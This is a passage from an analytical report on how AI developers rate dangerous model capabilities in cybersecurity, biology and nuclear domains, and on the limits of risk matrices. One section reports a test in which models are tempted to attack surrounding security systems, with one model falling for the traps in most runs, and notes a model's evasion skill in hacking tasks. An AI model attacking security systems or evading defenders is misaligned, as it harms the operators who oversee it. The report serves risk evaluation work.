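Cyber tests run on computers, so a model can attempt the actual task instead of a stand-in. The tests can use the same software that companies use. In biology, testers have to use harmless organisms or written questions, and a person with limited laboratory skills usually has to carry out the model's advice.

A computer can also check whether the model has retrieved a hidden piece of text from the target, so no expert has to grade written answers. Evaluators can therefore practically run hundreds of challenges several times each. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating, while the novices in the Active Site biology trial needed eight weeks just to attempt their tasks.

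Automatic checks can still go wrong. OpenAI found that the grader for one public test couldn't reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it had another AI agent review the work. In a different test, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another one from its training data. The test counted this as a success, which overstates Astra's ability to work out something new, though either flaw would serve a real attacker.

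A newly discovered flaw is strong evidence of a model's cyber capability because the software's maker can confirm it and the model can't have memorised it. The maker can then repair the flaw, which removes much of the danger the test created, whereas a new pathogen produced in a test would remain a danger.

Real incidents provide evidence that tests can't. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened before any OpenAI model had the top rating, and it did not involve Astra.

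Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, so the incident was not misuse in the usual sense. It is evidence of what the models could do, but not of how much they would help a criminal. OpenAI quickly turned the incident into a new test, with traps that tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol fell for the traps in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Based on later testing, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards it used for public models at the time would have prevented the break-in.

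Records of criminal attacks are less helpful for rating a particular model. An investigator may know what a thief took without knowing whether AI wrote any of the code. Attacks are also so common that a modest contribution from AI would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth in crime.

### From a test to real harm

The tests are good evidence that AI models can find and exploit flaws. To carry out a severe attack, a criminal also needs access to such a model without effective safeguards, a target with a useful flaw, a way to evade the defenders or act before they can respond, and a plan for using the break-in to cause serious damage.

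Astra had favourable conditions in the expert-led assessments. It had each product's source code and standard research tools, and it worked in a laboratory where no security staff were trying to remove it. On Irregular's shorter tasks, its average success rate was 100% for finding and exploiting flaws but 52% for evasion, so it seems weaker at staying hidden. An attacker who needs weeks inside a bank's network depends on staying hidden much more than one who wants to cause quick, obvious damage.

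Better public benchmarks would help only partly. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* quotes a warning that the field is "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater, who heads a testing company, told Axios that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He wanted new tests to use longer attacks and realistic networks, and to measure how much effort or money success requires.

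Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost roughly a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. An attacker with a fixed budget and plenty of targets could therefore achieve about three times as many successes, even if Astra could do nothing that the older model couldn't.

The tests could also understate the danger. Astra's failure against fully hardened targets does not show that a small hospital with old software and no security team is safe. Criminals can choose the weakest target, so widespread help with ordinary attacks could do more total damage than a rare ability to defeat the best defences. The move from Tier 1 to Tier 2 may therefore matter more to most organisations than the move to Tier 3.

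Most break-ins fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A stolen customer database is costly, but the company can usually recover. The test results justify strict control of models like Astra, but they don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because that depends on the defenders and on how much vital equipment an attacker could disrupt at once.

### The balance between attack and defence

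The abilities that make a model useful to attackers also make it useful to defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* points out that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. A security team has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and may need to show that the flaw is exploitable before a manager will fund the repair. After the expert-led assessments, Astra wrote reports and repairs for the flaws it had found.

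Google recommends only moderate protection for the weights of a model at its critical cyber level. It accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft. It therefore thinks the benefits of stronger security probably don't justify the harm to innovation.

This argument is strongest if defenders have had an equally good model for some time, because they could already have fixed many of the flaws that a thief would find with the stolen copy. The argument is also more plausible for software than for biology, since a company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

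The argument is weaker where repairs are slow. Many organisations delay updates, and some industrial equipment is hard to update without shutting it down. Society also can't adapt to a theft it doesn't know about, and a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Google's recommended security level isn't designed mainly to stop states, yet Google names them as the likely thieves. Google says its actual security may exceed the recommendation, which would reduce the problem for its own models but not for other companies that follow the recommendation.

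OpenAI has been more cautious with Astra. It encrypts saved copies of the model and restricts access to them. It expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If that happens, a developer that withholds its best model from defenders could leave them relying on a worse one.

Both companies have tried giving defenders early access, which is a sensible compromise because it gives security teams time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model without safeguards. But the first organisations to join such programmes will tend to have good security staff already. OpenAI acknowledges that defenders are often "outnumbered and under-resourced", and a town council with one computer technician is unlikely to apply. The council will benefit mostly when its software suppliers use the model and send it the fixes.

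### After a model reaches the top level

A Critical rating is most informative to analysts the first time a model gets it. GPT-6 Astra's rating in September showed that OpenAI thought its models had entered a new stage. Both GPT-6.2 models got the same rating in November, which shows only that they are still in that stage. Because Critical is the highest level, the rating can't show which of these models is more capable.

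The rating is still somewhat useful as a minimum. Customers and governments can learn from it that a model needs strong safeguards, and it can show that the ability is spreading to cheaper models. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, a lower-cost alternative to Astra, at High in September. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, reached Critical eight weeks later.

Analysts comparing models above the threshold have to use the underlying evidence. Models can still improve on several measures, such as performance against fully hardened targets, success at evasion, and the cost of each successful attack. A report that a successor had solved some of Irregular's seven hardest challenges would be more informative than another Critical rating.

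OpenAI could add a higher level, but it would need to impose a duty that Critical doesn't. Otherwise it would have the same weakness as the old Low and Medium levels. A higher level might permanently limit a model to vetted defenders, or require a government's agreement before release. Without a higher level, OpenAI can still strengthen its safeguards for each new model, but outsiders have no advance commitment to hold it to.

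In August, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and that it would revise the framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models. It did not name a level above Critical. Google expects its levels to change and may add tracked levels in more domains, but those would be below the critical level, so they wouldn't help distinguish the strongest models.

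The threshold may also shift as defences improve. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be challenging. One difficulty is that a "hardened" system is only as strong as the defences of its time. If defenders use AI to remove the flaws Astra can find, a model with Astra's abilities might no longer meet the definition of Critical in a few years. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to lower the rating of an unchanged model or tie the definition to the defences of 2026, much as it tied its biological baseline to the tools of 2021.

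## Nuclear and radiological misuse, and why its cells are often empty

Analysts argue about which level a model has reached in biology and cybersecurity, but models often have no assigned level for nuclear and radiological harm. OpenAI does not rate its models in this category, and Anthropic dropped it from its voluntary policy in 2026.

### Three subjects that share a name

"Nuclear risk from AI" can refer to three things. Someone could use a model to help build or obtain a nuclear weapon. Someone could use it to help cause radiological harm, which means exposing people or places to radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Or a government that already has nuclear weapons could use AI when deciding whether to fire them. Only the first two are misuse domains in these grids. The third doesn't require a new attacker, and the worry is that leaders might get bad advice or hand over too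 much control to AI.

Research on government decisions can easily be mistaken for a misuse test. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark the company built with CSIS and published on 3 December. They gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 responses. In the same crises, some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23% of the time and others 8%. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

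These results matter to governments that use AI for analysis, although seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The results don't belong in a misuse cell, because whether a model recommends restraint or escalation doesn't show whether it could help someone build a weapon.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI explains in its 2026 legal framework why it treats nuclear and radiological threats differently from biological and chemical ones. The argument goes roughly like this, with the fourth step left unstated:

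1. Making a working nuclear weapon takes a great deal of information and expertise, which is classified.
2. A person with that knowledge would still face large physical barriers, such as getting fissile material (the nuclear material a weapon needs) and specialised equipment.
3. Because of the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.
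4. A developer shouldn't publish levels that it can't properly test.
5. Therefore OpenAI sets no nuclear levels for now. It will keep working on threat models and consult national security officials about how to assess the risk.

The first two premises are reasons to think the risk is low, while the third is a reason to think OpenAI can't measure it. All three can be true, but they support different entries in the cell. If the barriers are enough to show that the risk is low, OpenAI could write "low" and explain why. But if answering the question requires classified information, OpenAI doesn't know how much its models help.

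Secrecy keeps the most sensitive facts out of a model's training data, which makes the model less useful to an attacker. But it also means that staff without clearance may not recognise a dangerous answer.

The third premise depends on the word "fully", since OpenAI has already studied part of the question. When it released o1 in December 2024, OpenAI reported radiological and nuclear tests that used no classified information. It believed that o1, with its safeguards, could not meaningfully help develop such weapons. OpenAI also said that it couldn't assess certain steps and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy, but a partial result with these limits stated is more useful than an empty cell.

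Leaving the cell blank now is reasonable. A model that fails on public knowledge is unlikely to help with the secret parts, but the much stronger models of 2026 might pass every unclassified test, and those results wouldn't show whether they could help with the secret parts. OpenAI would then need classified testing most for its strongest models. The capabilities assessment in OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 has chapters on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none on nuclear risk.

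### State programmes and radiological harm

The argument from physical barriers is strong for individuals and small groups. CSIS calls nuclear proliferation by far the most physically and institutionally difficult of the domains it examined, because AI can't supply an ordinary user with materials, facilities or state authority. It compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. AI can add some missing rungs, but how much they help depends on how many the attacker already has.

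A government with scientists, industry and a civilian nuclear sector already has many of the resources needed to build a nuclear weapon. CSIS cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI may help such states overcome gaps in technical and tacit knowledge. AI might also make a secret programme harder to detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring the use of AI for satellite images and verification, but CSIS warns that commercial AI may improve faster than international monitoring.

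In March 2025, Anthropic added a cell for this kind of user, a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons. The company expected this threshold to require stronger protection than the lower one, which in the May 2025 policy covered people with basic technical backgrounds. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy removed the nuclear part of both thresholds and left nuclear risk to Anthropic's separate compliance framework.

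Safeguards that work on a novice may fail against a state. Google's assumption that the people who want CBRN weapons are poor at stealing models is plausible for a small group, but a government seeking a nuclear weapon may have a capable intelligence service. A single nuclear level that averaged the two kinds of user would misrepresent both, so a useful grid would need at least two cells for nuclear risk.

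OpenAI's argument is weakest for radiological harm, because its premises are about nuclear weapons. Radiological harm doesn't require a working weapon design or fissile material, and hospitals and industry use radioactive materials legally. Access to those materials is still a barrier, but a different one. In 2024, OpenAI said that studying how people secure radiological material would require the Energy Department's involvement, so secrecy may limit this work as well.

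A better reason to leave out radiological harm is that a radiological attack would usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion. It could therefore fall below the threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's voluntary framework. This reason is less convincing for the legal framework, where $1 billion in losses from one incident is enough to meet the threshold, because an attack that killed few people could still close part of a city. OpenAI doesn't make either argument in its legal framework, so readers can't tell whether it considers the radiological risk small, hard to measure, or both.

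### What the CBRN label can hide

In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gave the model a single rating of Medium for the whole CBRN category. That rating alone doesn't show whether a nuclear result influenced it, though a reader may reasonably assume that someone tested all four kinds of weapon.

The current legal framework has a similar problem, since its upper CBRN tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. A model that could help a novice with a nuclear weapon, but not with a biological or chemical one, would not meet the definition of Tier 2. OpenAI would probably respond to such a model anyway, but the published tier does not require it to. A simple fix would be to label the tiers "biological and chemical" and add a separate nuclear line, even one without a rating.

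### Testing with the US government

A developer can get around some of the secrecy by letting a government test its model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024) reported on tests of Anthropic's Claude by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. A month earlier, President Biden had called on the department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings.

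After a year of these tests in a secure environment, the partners developed a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish these conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed sharing with the company. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.

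Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so the partners couldn't simply test the classifier on real conversations. Anthropic invented test prompts instead, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the process.

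In August 2025, Anthropic published these results from the preliminary test:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons queries detected | 94.8% |
| Harmless queries wrongly flagged | None |
| Labels that were correct overall | 96.2% |

The classifier missed 5.2% of the worrying queries, and with no false alarms, those misses must account for the whole 3.8% overall error. This gives the share of test prompts that were worrying:

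3.8% / 5.2% ≈ 73%

If the test had about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. The absence of false alarms on those 80 is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, the upper end of a 95% interval.

Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter, because nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. Suppose that 20 of every million conversations are worrying and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 19 of the 20, along with roughly 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic found false alarms in real use when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

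Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic was using the classifier on a limited amount of Claude's traffic. Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. This work is useful, but it doesn't fill the capability cell, because the classifier detects what a conversation is about, not how good Claude's answers are. Anthropic's announcement gave no findings from the NNSA's year of testing about how much Claude could help someone.

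OpenAI has also worked with the US national laboratories. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, its models were to support a programme to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials, and OpenAI researchers with security clearance would review uses and advise on safety. Cleared staff could be valuable for classified tests, but the programme was meant to use the models and didn't produce a public rating of them.

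Arrangements like these depend on politics. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The dispute put work on misuse at risk, although it was about military use: Anthropic wanted assurances that its models wouldn't fire weapons, nuclear or conventional, without human involvement. By June, the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* described the two sides as mending their relationship, but that doesn't establish that the testing for nuclear misuse continued.

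In August 2026, the administration finalised a newer federal programme of voluntary tests for the most advanced US models. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) describes the tests as measuring hacking capabilities, so the results might not show anything about a model's nuclear capability.

### What to write in an empty cell

An analyst who finds no nuclear rating should replace the blank with one of three entries.

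| Entry | When to use it | Example | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not assessed | The developer says it did no tests | Grok 4 | Who could test the model, and when |
| Assessed in secret | A test took place, but the result isn't public | Claude, tested by the NNSA | Which version they tested, and whether the result changed its safeguards |
| Judged low | Someone has published a conclusion and a basis for it | OpenAI's o1 | How good the evidence was, and whether it applies to newer models |

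Developers can themselves mix up capability and risk. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that the company does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities. It then cites strong controls on the spread of weapons and assesses xAI's models as generally posing a low risk of enabling malicious use. Those controls are a fair reason to expect few attacks, but they aren't evidence about what Grok 4 can do. The capability cell should be marked "not assessed", and the argument about controls belongs in a separate note on risk.

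The meaning of "judged low" also depends on how the model was tested. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes tests in which an outside group asked broad questions about radiological and nuclear risks, then probed the most worrying topics at length. The group found the answers accurate but not technically detailed enough to act on. It didn't measure uplift, so this is modest evidence of low capability. OpenAI's conclusion about o1 applied to the model with safeguards in place, so it doesn't show what someone who stole the weights could get after removing the refusals.

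A secret result is the hardest to interpret. If a developer releases a model after a classified test, the government may have found nothing alarming, found a problem that the developer then fixed, or lacked the power to stop the release. Publishing the result could do harm, because attackers could learn from a finding of high capability which model to use. A government could still disclose the date of the test, the model version it covered and whether the testers had full access, without revealing much about weapons.

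Each entry calls for a different response. A regulator who reads "not assessed" can ask for a test, but "assessed in secret" means someone with clearance has to look at the result. "Judged low" may justify spending the money on another domain, at least until a stronger model appears. If all three are left blank, people will tend to read the blank as "low", and a developer that never tested will get the same credit as one that tested carefully and found little.

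Outsiders can't always tell which entry is right, because even the existence of a classified test may be secret. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the safest wording is "no published assessment", followed by OpenAI's reasons for not rating nuclear capability.

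## Comparing ratings across domains and developers

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. This means Astra has passed both thresholds on the cybersecurity scale and the first of two on the biology and chemistry scale. OpenAI's framework has no rule for converting one scale into the other, so the ratings don't show that the model would be more dangerous in the hands of a hacker than in those of a bioterrorist.

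### Ranks without a common unit

Capability levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without measuring the distance between them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists four kinds of scale that the psychologist Stanley Stevens distinguished, each allowing more calculation than the one before it.

| Scale | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Telling whether two things are the same | Kinds of fruit |
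| Ordinal | Ranking them | School grades, positions in a race |
| Interval | Measuring the difference between them | Temperature |
| Ratio | Working out how many times larger one is | Weight, probability |

Capability levels show which of two ratings on the same scale is higher, but not by how much. Comparing levels across domains or developers also tells us little, just as coming second in a race at a village fair is no better than coming fifth in an Olympic final.

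Turning the labels into numbers and adding them up doesn't settle which model is riskier, because the result depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose one model is Critical in cybersecurity and below High in biology, while another is High in both. If below High, High and Critical are scored 0, 1 and 3, the totals are 3 and 2, and the first model looks riskier. If they are scored 0, 2 and 3, the totals are 3 and 4, and the second model looks riskier. Both sets of scores keep the levels in order, and there is no good reason to prefer either. Krisper calls numbers like these placeholders for the class labels.

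In every domain, OpenAI's High level means that a model makes an existing route to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical means that it opens a new one. OpenAI also uses a single definition of severe harm for all the domains, but Stelling and colleagues gave it only partial credit for this definition because it doesn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to it.

The definition also treats deaths and money as alternatives. Analysts will usually count harm from a biological attack in deaths and harm from a cyber attack in dollars, so they need an exchange rate to compare the two. OpenAI's legal framework sets its limits at 50 deaths or $1 billion, which implies $20 million per death if the two limits are equally bad. On the same assumption, xAI's limits of 100 deaths or $1 billion imply $10 million per death. The limits in OpenAI's voluntary framework, "thousands" of casualties and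 "hundreds of billions" of dollars, are too vague to give a rate. 9,000 casualties and $200 billion would imply about $22 million per casualty, while 2,000 casualties and $900 billion would imply $450 million.

### The same word at different companies

Comparing developers within one domain avoids the problem of converting ratings between domains, but companies define the same labels differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 developers, including Microsoft, which uses the labels Low, Medium, High and Critical. The table applies OpenAI's and Microsoft's definitions to three imaginary models, each able to do only what its row describes.

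| What the model can do | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Help someone with a science education create and deliver a known biological weapon | High | High |
| Help an expert develop and deliver a new biological threat that isn't highly dangerous | Below High | High |
| Greatly lower the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known biological threat | High | Critical |

Microsoft's column also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, so a Microsoft model could be rated High for a risk that OpenAI's column doesn't include. Microsoft's definitions are closer to the ones OpenAI used in 2023, when helping an expert develop a novel threat was enough for High. OpenAI has since changed its definitions, so its ratings from 2024 and 2026 aren't directly comparable either.

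Meta's moderate and high levels depend on how much a model helps someone carry out a threat scenario, while its critical level depends on whether the model "uniquely" enables one. The scenarios range from known weapons with a medium impact to novel weapons. Meta could therefore rate a model critical for helping less skilled people with a known weapon, which is closer to OpenAI's High level.

Some frameworks don't have comparable levels. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 policies. A table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes one framework that bases thresholds on public benchmark scores and another that sorts misuse into just "low risk" and "risk identified". An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many frameworks don't explicitly link capabilities to possible real-world effects. Without that link, nobody can check whether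 two differently worded thresholds describe roughly the same danger.

Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the combined risk from all developers, and that incompatible tiers make it hard to see the total or how much each system adds to it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that one company's safety measures are less effective if others don't adopt comparable ones. It proposes a procedure for comparing and auditing companies' thresholds in cyber, biology and automated AI research, and would let each company set stricter ones internally. It doesn't supply a full set of validated thresholds.

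Until developers adopt something like this, the best way to compare their models is to give them the same test under the same conditions. For instance, SecureBio's test can rank models from different companies by their virology knowledge, whatever label each company uses. But it can't show whether an advance in virology matters more than one in hacking.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Safety engineers had a similar argument about the risk matrix, which plots likelihood against severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, a problem called range compression, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

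Krisper retells an example from Cox in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the 10-pound leak would get a higher severity rating. It would therefore be rated the greater risk, although it spills less than a fifth as much fuel.

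Cox's most striking claim is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out the example behind the claim. The matrix has two rows and two columns. It rates a risk high if both likelihood and severity are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. Likelihood falls as severity rises:

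likelihood = z − severity

Suppose that z is 0.75, that both quantities run from 0 to 1, and that anything above 0.5 counts as high. The expected loss is then:

expected loss = likelihood × severity = (0.75 − severity) × severity

| Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
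| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

A risk gets a low rating only if its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5, because otherwise either the severity or the likelihood is above 0.5. The expected loss is 0.125 at both ends of that range, peaks at about 0.141 halfway between them, and is below 0.125 everywhere outside the range. Every low-rated risk is therefore worse than every medium-rated one. A manager who used the matrix to choose between a low and a medium risk would be wrong every time, and would do better by tossing a coin, which would be right half the time. The same reversal happens for any z between 0.5 and 1.

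Better colouring can't fully solve the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that points with equal expected loss lie on a curve, while matrix cells have straight edges, so some cells will always contain points from both sides of a curve. Cox therefore proposed a minimum standard, weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The two-by-two matrix meets this standard because two values above 0.5 multiply to more than 0.25, and two values below 0.5 multiply to less. The matrix still fails in the example because the standard doesn't cover the middle category.

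Real risks rarely lie on such a line. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the idea on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). The matrix still placed the larger risks in the higher category, although the risks in its low category varied by a factor of a thousand. It reversed the order only when the researchers added artificial data points that fitted the general pattern. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them, which seems fair, given how modest the practical problem was.

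### What carries over to capability grids

Analysts rate a model in a capability grid by comparing what it can do with a written definition, rather than by multiplying likelihood by severity. Cox's reversal therefore can't arise in the same way within a column.

Some of Cox's other criticisms do apply. Very different models can fall in the same cell, especially at the top of a scale. Cox also warned that users can give opposite ratings to the same risk because the inputs need interpretation, and users could likewise disagree about what "meaningful" means in OpenAI's definition of High.

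Ratings in a grid also can't be added up. According to the international standard on risk assessment that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, nobody can define how many low risks equal a medium one. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) gave AI developers a similar warning, though it strongly recommended that they use risk matrices.

The same reversal can occur when a reader sorts the columns by label. Cyber attacks are common and usually recoverable, while biological attacks are rare but could be far worse, and this pattern causes the reversal in Cox's example. Suppose a model's Critical rating in cyber means it adds a 1% yearly chance of a $300 billion loss, and its High rating in biology means it adds a 0.5% yearly chance of a $2 trillion loss. The expected yearly losses are $3 billion and $10 billion, so biology has the lower label but the larger risk. These figures are invented, and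 other figures could give the opposite order with the same labels.

### Columns that move together

Automating AI research could affect all the domains at once, although separate ratings, and often separate specialists, make it easy to treat them as separate problems. Suppose a company expects its models to reach Critical in biology in 20 months and needs 12 months to build the safeguards. If AI makes research five times as fast, the models reach Critical in four months, before the safeguards are ready. A high rating for AI self-improvement therefore also suggests that the other ratings could change quickly. The effect would probably be uneven, because faster AI research doesn't supply fissile material or the laboratory measurements that some biological tools need.

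Theft also connects the columns, since a thief who takes a model's weights gets its abilities in every domain. Suppose a company estimates the expected harm from a theft at $40 million in each of three domains, and better security would cost $100 million. The upgrade costs more than the expected harm in any one domain, but it is worth buying if the harms add up to $120 million. Adopting the strictest security that any single column requires wouldn't help, because no column requires the upgrade on its own.

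The same is true of a jailbreak that works across domains. If the safeguards in two domains each have a 5% yearly chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both will fail in about one year in 400. If one jailbreak always defeats both, they will fail together in about one year in 20. Krisper describes a similar concern in car safety, where engineers may split a strict safety requirement into looser requirements for several components only if those components are independent.

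Attackers can also switch domains. Caputo and colleagues note that a group interested in biological terrorism might be willing to use chemical weapons for similar purposes. Blocking help in one domain may therefore prevent less harm than its column in the grid suggests, if the model is still useful in another.

A profile also tells the reader less when its columns are related. Krisper points out that two strongly correlated factors provide little more information than one. If a single improvement in reasoning raises a model to High in three domains, the three ratings partly reflect the same change, though each domain still needs its own safeguards.

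### Dimensions and causal pathways

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a way to describe what different risks have in common. He classifies six risks, including CBRN and cyber offence, along seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether someone means to cause the harm
- **Competency:** whether the harm comes from the AI succeeding at something or failing
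- **Entity:** whether humans, AI or both cause it
- **Polarity:** whether it comes from one agent or from several interacting
- **Linearity:** whether it follows a direct path or involves feedback and cascades
- **Reach:** whether it stays mostly with those involved or spreads to third parties
- **Order:** whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

Chin links the dimensions to possible responses. Customer checks and stronger model security, for example, are relevant to any intentional harm, so a company can see that one measure would help in several columns.

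The dimensions are less useful for comparing the main misuse domains. Chin gives CBRN and cyber offence the same entry on six of the seven. They differ only on entity, because an AI could in theory carry out a cyber attack without human involvement. Some entries are also debatable. He classes both risks as having "internalized" reach, meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, but an epidemic would spread to other people.

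Chin's second method maps the steps from a hazard to an event and then to its consequences. In cyber, the hazard is a capable model, the event is an attack, and the consequences depend on the target. Analysts can mark where measures such as limiting the model's capabilities or strengthening the target's defences might interrupt the sequence. A pathway can also cross domains, which a grid can't show. In one of his examples, an AI race leads to an authoritarian regime using AI for a cyber attack on an autonomous weapons system.

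A set of scenario flowcharts is more complex than a grid. A grid with three domains and three levels has nine cells and fits on a page. Covering ten scenarios in each domain would take 30 flowcharts, which analysts would have to revise as models and defences changed. Chin acknowledges that each of his pathways covers only one scenario, that other dimensions might be useful, and that he assigns no probabilities.

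Probabilities would provide the missing common unit. Krisper wants analysts to replace risk matrices with ranges of real quantities. Caputo and colleagues describe tiers in which an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, would not be. Such tiers would allow comparisons across domains only if the estimates were good. In the cyber model by Murray and colleagues, human and simulated experts' estimates of the increase in risk sometimes differed more than tenfold, and biology has much worse data than cyber. A ranking based on estimates like these could easily be wrong.

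### In defence of coarse labels

Much of this criticism concerns comparisons that grids don't need to support. A developer can decide whether a model is good enough at biology to require biological safeguards without knowing whether cyber is more dangerous. If both domains need safeguards, it can protect both. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes a similar limit in its own matrices, which it presents as coarse tools that can show large differences in risk but not fine detail.

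A coarse label can also be more useful than a precise estimate if people agree on it early. Caputo and colleagues argue that tiers make companies decide in advance which levels of risk are serious and commit to a response. If a company waits for a precise estimate of a finished model's risk, people can use every uncertain number in it to argue for less protection. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, it tightened security within its existing levels without first having to settle how much damage, in dollars, the model might cause.

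Labels don't remove the temptation to argue over ratings, though. Krisper notes that in the car industry, moving a borderline case from the strictest safety class to the next one down can halve the development effort. An AI developer with a model just above the High threshold has a similar incentive to look for a reason to place it below.

The benefit to the public is also uncertain. For *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants and found that matrices were not always better than text at presenting risk information. They tested likelihood and impact matrices, so the result may not apply to capability grids, but it is a good reason to print each level's definition next to its name.

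The defence fails when someone uses the labels to divide a budget. Cox concluded that risk categories can't guide how to allocate resources effectively, and the same is true of capability levels. A government with money for one programme needs to know how much harm each option would prevent. It might prevent more by funding a cheap, effective measure in a domain rated High than by spending more on a domain rated Critical where extra money would achieve little.
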